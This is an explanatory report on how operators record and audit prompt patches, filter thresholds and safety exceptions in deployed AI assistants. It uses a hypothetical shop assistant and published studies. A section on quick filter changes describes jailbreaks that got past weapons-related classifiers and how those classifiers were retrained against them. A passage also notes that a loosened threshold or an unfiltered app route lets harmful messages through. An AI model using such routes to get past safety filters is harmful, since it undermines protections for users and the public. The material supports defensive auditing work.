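# Tracking and auditing patches and safety-filter exceptions in deployed AI systems

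## What patches and safety-filter exceptions are, and where they sit

A commercial AI assistant consists of a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and the ordinary software around it. That software supplies the model's standing instructions and settings, connects it to databases, and checks its inputs and outputs. Retraining a model takes time and money, so when an assistant produces bad responses, its operators often change something around the model instead. They add a sentence to the instructions or loosen a filter, and sometimes they exempt one customer from a check that keeps interfering with its use of the assistant.

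A *patch* is a small change made to a running AI system to correct one observed behaviour without redesigning or retraining the system. Each patch has a reason when someone adds it, but after a year or two there may be dozens, made by people who never spoke to each other, and the system may behave in ways that nobody chose or tested. Tracking patches means knowing which are in force, since when and why. Auditing them means checking that the record matches the running system and that the patches still make sense together.

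### One request and the places it passes

In a hypothetical case, an online kitchen-equipment shop runs a customer-service assistant on a model rented from a provider. The shop's software reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's programs send requests to another's. A customer asks the assistant for a refund because a boning knife arrived with a chipped blade.

The message first goes through an input filter, a smaller model called a classifier that scores each message for violence and a few other categories. The software then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to block the message. With the threshold at 0.5, it blocks a message that scores 0.6. In the spring, the filter stopped a run of customers who were asking about knives, so a support engineer raised the threshold to 0.7. This change, the knife patch, resolved the complaint, but the threshold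 applies to every message, so messages on any subject that score between 0.5 and 0.7 now get through.

Filters usually also come with a blocklist of words, addresses or accounts that the software always stops, and an allowlist of those it always lets through. The supplier decides how much of this setup an operator can change. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft lets every customer set the severity thresholds of the filters on the models it sells, but requires approval before a customer turns those filters partly or fully off. As worded, this policy doesn't require approval for a very permissive threshold, which in practice may be close to having no filter.

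Next the request goes to a model, and the choice of model is itself a setting. Providers often run several models under one product name and route requests among them. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's notices, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering on 29 October 2026 for people on the Free and Go plans and for those not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, the change applied only to the model ChatGPT can switch to when a user runs out of GPT-6 messages. A Plus subscriber could therefore notice a different style partway through the day without having changed any settings. Providers also change models without renaming them. In May 2026, OpenAI adjusted the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, and it recorded the change publicly in a dated entry in its *Model Release Notes*.

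Along with the customer's message, the model receives the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator puts before anything the user writes. A *prompt patch* is a patch made by adding, changing or deleting text in the system prompt. The shop's prompt contains two. After complaints that the assistant kept redirecting customers with broken goods without helping them, a product manager added the refund patch: "If an item arrived damaged, offer a refund straight away." Two months later, the assistant promised a refund to a man who had dropped his own blender, and a colleague added the approval patch forty lines further down: "Never promise a refund before a member of staff has approved it." Each patch is reasonable, and both apply to the chipped knife.

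A system prompt may not be stored in a single file. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding assistants, which ran from 245 to 1,490 lines. In Google's Gemini CLI, separate functions assemble the prompt at the moment of use, and feature flags control which sections are included. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release, often for some users only. Mason had to write a program to put the sections together, and turned on as many flags as possible. A user with fewer flags on would get a different prompt.

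Instructions also reach the model in the descriptions of its tools, which are programs it can call to do things like look up an order or pay a refund. In the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code, Mason found three slightly different wordings of the rule that the assistant must read a file before editing it. One was in a general section and the other two were in the definitions of two tools. In the shop, the engineer who connected the payment system might have written "use for damaged goods" into the refund tool's description, where the people who maintain the prompt wouldn't think to look.

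The shop's software also sends settings that control how much the model reasons before it answers, how random its word choice is (the sampling temperature), and how long the answer can be. These settings can affect safety even though they look harmless. For example, a tighter length limit can cut off the end of a reply, where warnings often appear.

Suppose the model now calls the refund tool. A permission rule in the shop's own code checks the call, allows refunds of up to £50 and passes larger ones to a person. Because ordinary code enforces the rule, it holds however the model has read its prompt. Finally, an output filter blocks replies that contain phone numbers or home addresses. The head of support exempted trade accounts from this filter because restaurants that buy in bulk need the courier's number. The knife's owner has an ordinary account, so the filter checks the reply before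 it appears on the screen.

The table shows where patches and exceptions usually sit in a hosted service. The times are approximate, and a firm with a strict release procedure will take longer.

| Where behaviour can change | Who can usually change it | How fast | What trace the change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's developers and product staff | Minutes | A version history if the text is kept with the code; perhaps nothing if someone edits it in a web console |
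| Tool descriptions | Whoever connects the tool, sometimes an outside supplier | Minutes to days | The history of the tool's code, separate from that of the prompt |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | The operator's developers; the provider for defaults | Minutes | A line in a configuration file, and the request log if it stores settings |
| Model routing | The provider; the operator where it can choose | At once | A release note, and the model name in the log of each reply |
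| Feature flags | Engineers and product managers | Seconds | The flag tool's own log, without the prompt that resulted |
| Input and output classifiers | The filter's supplier | Days to weeks | A version number, if the supplier gives one |
| Filter thresholds | The operator's administrators | Minutes | The new value, often without a reason |
| Blocklists and allowlists | Support and moderation staff | Seconds | The entry itself, often without a name or date |
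| Agent permission rules | Engineers and security staff | Minutes to days | A policy file's history, and a log of refused actions |

The quickest changes tend to leave the poorest records, and people use them when something has gone wrong. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 research papers on system-level instructions, notes that providers can rewrite prompts at short notice and often do so ad hoc, in reaction to a problem.

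### Guardrails, exceptions and gaps

The two filters and the £50 rule are *guardrails*, components outside the main model that check inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Neumann and colleagues report that developers also use prompts as guardrails. But an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, so it needs a different kind of audit.

The knife patch changed how strict a filter is for everyone, while the trade exemption changed only who is subject to the filter. An *exception* is a decision, or an unnoticed gap, that exempts some user, product or traffic from a guardrail that otherwise applies. The trade exemption is an approved exception because the head of support made it on purpose and could say why. Suppliers grant exceptions too, such as Microsoft's approvals for switching filters off.

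An unnoticed gap has the same effect as an exception, but nobody decided to create it. Suppose the shop releases a phone app, and the contractor who builds it sends customers' messages straight to the provider and the replies straight back, so nothing from the app goes through the output filter. Because nobody exempted the app's users, the shop has no approval on file, no recorded reason to reconsider and no end date. An auditor can find approved exceptions by reading records, if people kept them, but finding a gap requires comparing the traffic that should go through the filter with the traffic that does. Some cases fall in between, such as an allowlist entry that somebody added during an outage and then forgot. It began as a decision but is now hard to tell from a gap.

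The *effective configuration* of a response is everything in the assistant's setup that shaped it: model version, assembled prompt, settings, filters, flags and exceptions. For the chipped knife, it includes the model that the router picked, both refund lines, the tool descriptions, a violence threshold of 0.7 and a working output filter. A restaurant that wrote in the same minute would have had a different configuration. The provider's own features count as well. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists users' custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that matter besides the model.

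### Contradictions in code and in prompts

The word "patch" comes from software, but the comparison misleads in one respect, because conflicting rules are easier to trace in code. A programmer who writes two incompatible rules often finds out quickly, because the program will not compile or a test fails. Code can also contradict itself without causing an error, as when a later line overwrites a value set earlier, but the outcome is normally the same on every run, and someone can trace it to the line.

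A prompt has no such checks by default. Mason writes that when two instructions conflict, the model resolves the conflict without logging an error or warning, and what it does depends on which instruction happens to weigh more that time. In the shop, one customer with a damaged pan is offered a refund immediately, while the next is told that a member of staff must look into it first. Both replies are polite and fluent, and nothing in the log marks either as a fault. The colleague who wrote the approval patch may have tried it on three examples, seen it work, and stopped testing.

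Writing the patch in plain English also helps less than one would expect. Some of the papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed praise prompts because anyone can read and edit them. Others warn that a readable instruction does not make the model's behaviour predictable, and that people mostly judge prompts by trial and error. Small changes in wording, such as "must" instead of "should", can alter the response. The person who approves a one-line prompt patch can therefore understand its wording without knowing how it will affect the model's behaviour.

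### How providers rank instructions

Providers try to settle some conflicts in advance by ranking instructions by source. OpenAI publishes its ranking, called the chain of command, in its *Model Spec* (2025). The version of 27 October 2025 puts "root" rules at the top. These come only from the document itself, and no message can override them. Next come system instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from the developer (the company that builds on the model), then those from the user. At the bottom are guidelines, which are defaults that can be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it.

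OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so what most people call the shop's system prompt belongs to the developer level in this scheme. The shop's rules therefore rank above the customer's wishes and below OpenAI's rules. If the customer pastes in an email in which the manufacturer demands an immediate refund, the model should treat the demand as information only.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganized it around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and called the hierarchy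 "fundamentally unchanged", but he found that the principle on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions, had moved from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The ranking of principles can therefore also change without any change by the operator.

The ranking is little help in choosing between the refund patch and the approval patch, since both are developer instructions. Under the 2025 text, the later of two equally ranked instructions prevails, but the detailed version of that rule refers to an instruction in a later *message*, and the shop's two lines are in the same message. The text therefore leaves it to the model whether the approval patch prevails because it comes forty lines further down. The ranking also describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document, partly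 because training can lag behind a revision and cannot cover every situation.

### Who can see what

Neumann and colleagues call these layers of instructions a "prompt stack" and point out that the parties who write them cannot fully see one another's constraints. The customer sees little beyond the conversation. The shop sees its own prompt, but OpenAI states that developers may not know what its system messages contain, or even that there are any. Most providers keep their prompts confidential to protect commercial secrets and because published safety instructions are easier to work around.

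The provider also sees only part of the system. It receives the shop's prompt, but the filters, the £50 rule and the trade exemption run on the shop's side, and the request need not mention them. According to OpenAI, the model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. The shop's own records are scattered, with the threshold in a support engineer's console and the reason for the trade exemption in somebody's email. The shop cannot reconstruct a system message it never saw, but it can gather its own records in one place and log the model name and time of every reply, so that it can compare a sudden change in behaviour with the provider's release notes.

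## How patches pile up

Suppose the kitchen shop stops selling a copper pan but the assistant keeps recommending it. The lasting fix is to correct the product database that the assistant searches, but the database team can't get to it for three months, so a manager adds the patch "Do not recommend the copper pan" to the prompt. The complaints stop. Once the database team deletes the pan, the patch is no longer needed, but nobody removes it. When the shop brings the pan back the following year, the assistant won't recommend it, and nobody remembers why.

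The manager needed only one complaint to add the line, but deleting it would take much more evidence. Somebody would have to show that the fault won't come back, and a few months without complaints don't show that. The complaints may have stopped because the line works, because the database is now correct, or because customers lost interest in copper pans, and the logs would look the same in each case. Only a test with the line removed could distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs one, the cautious choice is to leave the line in.

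### The goblin instruction

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such line back to its cause. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the level alarming at the time.

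Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's personalities. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, each with its own system prompt, and the "Nerdy" prompt asked for playful language. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

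The Nerdy prompt explained only part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creature words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as the habit grew under that prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Developers also reuse a model's responses as examples for later training, which can reinforce a tic. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example responses used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

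In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and the company added a line to the developer prompt. The line, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), forbids talk of goblins, five other named creatures and any "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

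The line applies to Codex and doesn't change the model itself. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about 'goblins'* reports that LMArena, a site where people compare replies from anonymous models, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction and saw plenty of gremlins and trolls. The line also covers frogs, because they are animals, although OpenAI had found that most uses of "frog" in the training examples were legitimate. OpenAI's account gives no figures on how well the line worked or whether it changed anything else in Codex's replies.

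Reports differ on how often the line appears. tportal's *Zašto je OpenAI-jev agent dobio zabranu pričanja o mitološkim bićima i životinjama?*, a Croatian news report, counts it twice in one published document. A French article, *GPT-5.5 s'est mis à parler de gobelins*, counts it four times in the code. They may have counted different files, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention the repetition. The number matters to anyone who wants to remove the patch. If they deleted only one copy, the others would stay in force, and the test would appear to show that deletion is harmless.

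OpenAI gives users who want the goblins back a short command that removes every line containing the word "goblins" from GPT-5.5's instructions and starts Codex with the rest. The command reads those instructions from an entry for GPT-5.5, which suggests that Codex keeps a separate set for each model. If so, the patch can lapse when OpenAI retires GPT-5.5, unless somebody copies it into the next model's instructions.

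This case was easy because the fault was a rare word that a program can count and OpenAI could search its own training data. Finding the cause still took from November to about March. The shop rents its model, so it could only have added the line, and it would have had no way to know which later model made the line unnecessary.

### What developers do with prompts in public projects

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of how prompts change, followed prompts in Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It included only projects with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), ten contributors and six months of active development. The researchers compared successive versions of each file up to August 2024 and found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects. Two of them sorted the changes by type, and the total came to 1,463 because one revision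 can do several things.

Additions made up 30.1% of these edits and removals 8.8%, or about 3.4 additions for every removal. Most of the rest altered or reworded existing text. Developers most often changed the instructions and constraints on how to do the task, which is where a prompt patch would normally go. In that part of the prompt, 51.1% of the edits were additions and 13.2% were removals.

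Many of these additions weren't patches in this report's sense. The researchers had a language model sort the commits (saved sets of changes, each with a short message), and it classified 59.7% as new features and only 18.9% as bug fixes. The sorting method has a reported accuracy of 51%, so the split is rough, but it suggests that prompts grow mainly because products gain features.

Of the 931 commit messages Tafreshipour and colleagues examined, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change. Of those, 142 said only something like "Update prompts", and the other 62 (6.7% of all messages) described what had changed or why. The study looked only at commit messages, and some developers may have explained their changes in a discussion thread. Still, anyone reading a project's history later would usually have to guess what a line in the prompt was for.

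To find contradictions, the researchers asked a language model whether each change conflicted with the rest of its prompt. The model flagged 205 changes, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 of them:

- Eight put contradictory instructions in the same prompt. One prompt for writing a book said that chapters should be "a meaningful length and not short" and later said "Keep it short!"
- Four broke the prompt's structure, for example by misplacing a closing tag.
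- Three left an instruction and its label out of step. A developer changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but kept the tag for buying.

In another case, a developer edited the top of a prompt to ask the model for 150 lines of code at a time instead of 400, but the prompt's last line still asked for "the next 400 lines".

Fifteen in 1,262 is 1.2%, and the true rate may be higher because nobody checked the changes that the model passed. The risk adds up over a prompt's life. If each change had an independent 1.2% chance of introducing a contradiction and nobody repaired any, a prompt would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one after fifty changes. Mason also found such conflicts in the prompts of commercial coding assistants.

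The researchers also tried to test whether the changes had worked. They attempted to run the prompts from before and after the changes in the 101 projects with documented prompt changes, but only seven projects had usable tests or example inputs. In four of the seven, the response changed as the developer had intended. In two it stayed the same, and in one it changed in a way the developer hadn't asked for. Seven projects are too few to give a success rate. Without tests or example inputs, the developers of the other 94 would have had little to go on in deciding whether an old line was safe to remove.

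Later studies mostly concern context files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which programmers write standing instructions for a coding assistant. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed 67.0% of the Claude Code files in more than one commit. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that most changes to AGENTS.md files were small adjustments, with no clear pattern in when or how often they occurred.

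The best evidence of accumulation comes from *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), which tracks individual instructions from the commit that added them to any commit that removed them. It covers 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. Over a file's life, the number of instructions more than tripled, with a net gain of 4.7 per commit, excluding whole-file rewrites. Developers almost never removed instructions individually, so files grew until someone rewrote them, then started growing again. In the last version recorded, the median file held 39 instructions. These context files are closer to a programmer's notes to a tool than to a customer-service prompt, so the growth rate may not carry over, but people add a sentence after each annoyance in both.

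The effect of all this text is less clear. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) tested the same model with 35 successive releases of a harness, the software that gives a coding model its instructions and tools. Text processed per task rose by over 70%, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. Prompt text is only one part of a harness, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of patches.

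### Prompts that companies keep private

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public projects, which don't include prompts like the shop's. Tafreshipour and colleagues acknowledge that private and commercial development may differ from their sample. Private practice could be better, since a company may pay for tests and record its reasons in a ticket system that no researcher sees. It could also be worse if staff edit the live prompt in a web console that keeps no history. The public data don't show which is more common.

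Some providers publish their prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 dated releases of the official system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. On average, each new release added or removed a total of 1,319 words and changed the prompt's length by 362. If the prompt grew each time, Anthropic added about 840 words per release and deleted about 480. The prompts therefore didn't simply accumulate text, but a reworded paragraph counts as both a deletion and an addition, so the figures can't show how many old patches Anthropic dropped.

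Leaked prompts are a poor substitute for official records. The same study found that sequences of leaked prompts disagreed sharply with the official ones, and it treats the apparent changes between leaks as a sign of unreliable records. Even the real text of a prompt doesn't show why it was written that way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) captured the requests that five coding agents sent to their models and followed the instructions through 1,886 releases. It traced revisions to documented motives for the four open-source agents, whose development is public. The prompts that businesses write for their own customers are even harder to study, because outsiders usually have neither the text nor the reasons. Nobody outside these companies can say how many patches a typical company has in force or how long they last.

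### Why patches outlive their reasons

The best figures on how long temporary fixes last come from program code. Programmers often admit to a shortcut in a comment, such as "HACK: temporary workaround", which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) traced these comments through the histories of 477 open-source Python projects. A third of the projects were built on large language models (LLMs), a third used older machine learning, and the rest used neither.

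| | LLM projects | Older machine-learning projects | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median life of a debt comment | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Debt comments that developers removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Files whose first debt comment developers removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

In LLM projects, shortcuts that developers admitted to lasted a median of about a year and a half. Such shortcuts lasted even longer in ordinary software, so the problem isn't unique to AI. The last row shows that developers hardly ever removed the first shortcut in a file. Selvanayagam and colleagues think this is because later work comes to depend on it.

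When the researchers checked a sample of 377 comments by hand, 44% were not technical debt, so the lifetimes partly describe harmless remarks. The LLM projects were also younger than the others, which left less time for removals. The most important limitation is that the 553-day median describes comments in code, not prompt patches.

Programmers can also explain a workaround in a code comment, which the program ignores when it runs. One programmer in the sample wrote "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", referring to a software library, so the next person would know when to delete the workaround. A similar note in a system prompt would go to the model with everything else unless the operator's software stripped it out first, so the reason for a prompt patch normally has to be recorded somewhere else.

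In an earlier study, *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) searched 93,142 Python files that use language models, collected in January 2024, and found 6,042 comments admitting debt. They read a sample of 998 comments and found that 66 (6.61%) were about prompts. That was the largest of the five categories specific to language models, ahead of comments about settings such as temperature. The paper's figure of 54.49% is the share of all the debt comments, on any subject, that came from files using OpenAI's interface alone, not the share about prompts.

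The 6.61% share counts only what developers noticed and wrote down. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) argues that most "prompt debt" is silent, meaning prompts without owners or tests, and phrases whose purpose no one remembers, such as a stray "IMPORTANT!!!" Developers can't recognise a failure and write a comment about it if nobody has specified what the prompt should do. Dingler does not measure silent debt, which is inherently hard to count, but his argument is at least consistent with *Prompting in the Wild*, where seven of 101 projects were testable.

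Dingler attributes the lack of tests to cost. Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to rerun, but a prompt test requires paid calls to a model every time. Suppose the shop has 500 test conversations, samples five replies to each because the replies vary, and needs three model calls per reply. Checking whether it can delete one line of the prompt takes 7,500 calls, and another 7,500 if nobody saved results for the current version. Keeping the line adds a few words to each request, a small cost that nobody has to approve.

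The person who deletes the line also takes a personal risk. If the assistant recommends the copper pan again the next day, everyone will know who removed the instruction. If the line stays and makes some other reply slightly worse, nobody is likely to connect the two. Whoever wrote the patch may know why it was needed, but they may have left and taken that knowledge with them.

A new model is a good time to remove old prompt lines, since some of them correct habits that the new model doesn't have. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* tells developers to revisit their prompts and AGENTS.md files to avoid "bloated context". But this is also when a team knows least about how the model will behave, and is perhaps least willing to remove any line that might be protecting it.

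### Quick changes to filters

Safety filters can accumulate patches too, and there are sometimes good reasons to patch them quickly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such protections, Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but it allows weeks to months for new kinds of defence or changes to the overall design. Waiting months to close a known route to weapons advice would be reckless, so the quick adjustment comes first.

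One method is to have a language model write many variations on the reported jailbreak and train a new classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from past exercises in which people tried to break its filters. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and the share of attacks in the later half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

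The adjustment also increased the share of harmless questions that the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. Most users would see a much smaller effect because they rarely ask about anything so close to the forbidden subject. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce the false alarms by adding harmless biology material to the training data, which would be another adjustment to correct the first.

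A patch made by retraining a classifier is harder to remove than a line in a prompt, such as the goblin instruction, because no single part of the classifier deals with one jailbreak. To undo the change, Anthropic would have to either return to an earlier version, losing any later improvements, or retrain without the added examples. The important record is therefore the list of what went into each version and why.

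False alarms also lead users to seek exceptions. Anthropic lets users apply for an exemption if the classifiers block their legitimate work. A biologist who starts getting refusals after an update may well apply, and the exemption can then outlast the classifier version that made it necessary.

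## Building a register of everything in force

A *register* is a maintained list of every patch and exception in force in a system, with the reason, owner, scope, test and review date for each. Suppose the kitchen shop has no register and hires a new manager for its assistant after the people who wrote the prompt have left. She finds a prompt file in the code, a filter console, a page of feature flags and two years of support tickets. If she starts with the prompt file, she may document text that is not sent to any model. It is safer to start from the running system and work back to the reason for each patch or exception.

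### Capturing what the model receives

When software assembles a prompt at run time, the surest way to see the full prompt is to intercept the finished request. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, researchers installed each release of five coding agents in a fresh, isolated environment, redirected its traffic to their own server and submitted the same short message every time. The server saved the first complete request meant for the main model. The method doesn't need the source code, so it also worked on Claude Code, which is closed-source. The shop can do the same with a test copy of its assistant.

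These captures contained much more than system prompts. In the latest Claude Code release studied, tool definitions made up 77.4% of the request and the system prompt 13%. One tool's description was 19,290 characters long, longer than all the instruction text outside the tool definitions. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also put some of their own text in messages labelled as the user's. The manager should therefore save the whole request, including the tool definitions and every message.

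She also needs more than one capture per product. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, picks from nine base prompts by searching the model's name for strings such as "claude" or "gemini". In an agent called Pi, each tool adds its own guidelines to the prompt, so the text depends on which tools are active. If the shop has two products, two models and three on-off flags, it could have up to 2 × 2 × 2³ = 32 different prompts. A script can capture them all cheaply because the test server never has to call a model. Twenty flags would give over a million combinations for each product and model. In that case, the manager can capture the combinations that real customers have, then turn on each flag separately to see which text it controls.

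Before comparing captures, the script should substitute placeholders for values that vary between requests, such as the date, the customer's name and the order number. Mason found that, in 49 captured Claude Code sessions, the prompt varied within one version only in the section on the user's environment, which includes the working folder and the date. Without placeholders, these differences could make the script count one prompt as dozens.

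The first request in a conversation doesn't show everything either. Claude Code can compact a conversation that grows too long, replacing the history with a shorter version. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it then rereads the project's main instruction file but reloads instruction files in subfolders only when it needs them. The manager should also capture a long conversation and one that uses every tool.

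Intercepting requests can't reveal the provider's own system messages, because the provider adds them after the request arrives. In August 2025, the blogger Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without supplying it and got the right answer, apparently from such a message. The shop's register should include an entry for the provider's layer, with its contents marked unknown, so that nobody assumes the list is complete.

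### Finding the reason for each instruction

The manager now has to split the captured text into single instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* divides text into sentences and assigns every character to exactly one piece, so that nothing gets lost. For a register, the best unit is the smallest piece that somebody could sensibly remove separately. The sentence "Be brief and always give the order number", for example, contains two instructions. A heading can limit what follows, so each entry made from a list under "For trade customers" should have trade customers as its scope.

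To find out when an instruction was added, an auditor has to trace its line back to the commit that introduced it. The last commit that changed the line may only have corrected a spelling mistake. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a large collection of prompts from public code, uses the last commit to estimate when developers last modified each prompt.

Sometimes the line's history doesn't contain the cause. *Hidden in Plain Sight* points out that a developer can replace the model's instructions without editing any prompt file, by changing one line of code so that the model receives a different file. New text can also come from an outside software library or appear because someone turned on a flag. The researchers gave a language-model agent the requests from before and after each change, along with the code's history, and asked it to identify the commits responsible. Human reviewers checked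 798 of its answers and found 795 correct. The agent worked from the public histories of four open-source projects, and it would do worse at a company whose staff edit prompts in a web console.

The manager can often trace a commit to a pull request, which is a proposed change with its discussion attached, and from there to the original complaint. The researchers grouped the commits they had traced into 496 units, mostly pull requests. They found a stated reason for 90% of the units, but only 48% explained the change to the instructions themselves. Most of the others explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. Only 7% of pull requests had no stated reason, compared with 38% of commits made without a pull request. If the shop's developers skipped pull requests, the manager can search the support tickets from the weeks before each commit.

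Asking colleagues may help, but memories of old prompts are unreliable. Developers interviewed for *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) had trouble recalling earlier versions, and one mentioned "hundreds of prompts". *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* estimates that the chance of recovering an instruction's reason halves every 3.1 commits. The estimate is indirect, since it comes from a model fitted to deletion rates, but it suggests asking about the newest instructions first, while somebody may still remember why they were added.

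The manager also exports the filter thresholds, blocklists, allowlists, feature flags and permission rules, or copies them by hand if a console has no export function. A threshold of 0.7 doesn't look like a patch by itself, but she can find likely patches by comparing each setting with the supplier's default or its value at launch, then searching the tickets from around the date it changed.

Some instructions and settings will still have no known reason, and the register should mark them "reason unknown". If the manager has a guess, she should label it as a guess, because people soon take a plausible explanation in an official list as fact. She should expect many unknowns if the shop's prompt resembles the files in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, where only 0.9% of instructions had a recorded reason. An instruction without a known reason may still prevent a serious fault, so it stays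 in force and gets an owner and a review date like any other.

### What an entry contains

Here are possible entries for two of the shop's patches, the instruction on refund approval and the change to the violence filter.

| Field | Approval patch | Knife patch |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | P-014 | F-003 |
| Exact text or setting | "Never promise a refund before a member of staff has approved it." | Violence threshold 0.7 (previously 0.5) |
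| Layer | System prompt | Input filter |
| In force since | 11 May 2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| Triggering incident | Ticket 4127: the assistant promised a refund to a man who had dropped his own blender | Tickets 3960 to 3971: the filter blocked customers asking about knives |
| Intended effect | The assistant takes the details of a refund request but promises nothing until staff approve it | Ordinary questions about kitchen knives get through, and threats don't |
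| Scope | Web assistant, all models | Web assistant, all models, messages on every subject |
| Owner | Head of support | Lead support engineer |
| Approver | Product director | None recorded |
| Linked test | 20 refund conversations, including the blender and the chipped knife | 30 knife questions; test with threats not yet written |
| Known conflicts | P-009, which tells the assistant to offer refunds for damaged goods straight away | Lets through violent messages that score between 0.5 and 0.7 |
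| Review date | 1 December 2026, or the next change of model | 1 December 2026, or the next version of the filter |
| Removal condition | The assistant passes the linked test without the line | The filter passes both tests at a threshold of 0.5 |

The entry needs the exact text, rather than a summary such as "refund rule", so that a program can check whether that text is still in the prompt. If the same line appears in several places, as the press reported with the goblin instruction, the entry should list every place.

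The intended effect has to be specific enough that a test could show the patch didn't achieve it. "Better refund replies" is too vague, because nearly any reply could count as better. The scope should describe where the patch applies in practice, which may be much wider than the incident that prompted it, as with the knife patch.

The register should list owners by job title, because people leave. The approver is the person who accepted the risk, ideally someone other than the author. "None recorded" is a useful entry for the approver, because it lets the manager see that one engineer may have loosened a safety filter alone. An exception needs a few more fields, most importantly an exact list of who it covers and an end date.

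Some experimental evidence supports using separate fields. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, language models maintained prompts for writing tasks with hidden requirements, adding and deleting instructions after each round of complaints. In one version, they could attach a comment to each instruction, with fixed fields for the failure behind it, the suspected cause and later results. After 51 rounds, prompts with comments had 1.4% more instructions than a reference set, compared with 211.3% more for prompts without them. Both kinds satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the models wrote free-form comments instead. The maintainers were models and the requirements never changed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a shop's staff.

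The comments in this experiment never reached the model that carried out the tasks. The shop could similarly put the identifier P-014 beside the line in the prompt's source file and have its software remove the identifier before sending the request.

### Where to keep the register

The usual places each hold part of the information.

| Place | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source control | Each saved change to the text, with its author and date, and perhaps a discussion | Edits in web consoles, and which version is live |
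| Prompt registry | Versions of each prompt, and which one the application should use | The purpose of single lines, and most filters and permission rules |
| Configuration database | Current thresholds, flags and lists | Reasons, and old values unless it keeps a history |
| Governance inventory | The AI systems a company has, with their purpose, models and contacts | Individual patches, and changes between reviews |

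Programmers keep their code and its history in source control, usually Git. In *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026), a company stores its prompts there and changes them through pull requests. It also keeps documents that pair each prompt with typical outputs, which gives later readers some idea of how the prompt behaved at the time. When the team found wording that stopped the model from cutting off long tables, later projects got it through the shared repository. Sharing a patch this way saves work but widens its scope, so somebody has to update the scope field in the register.

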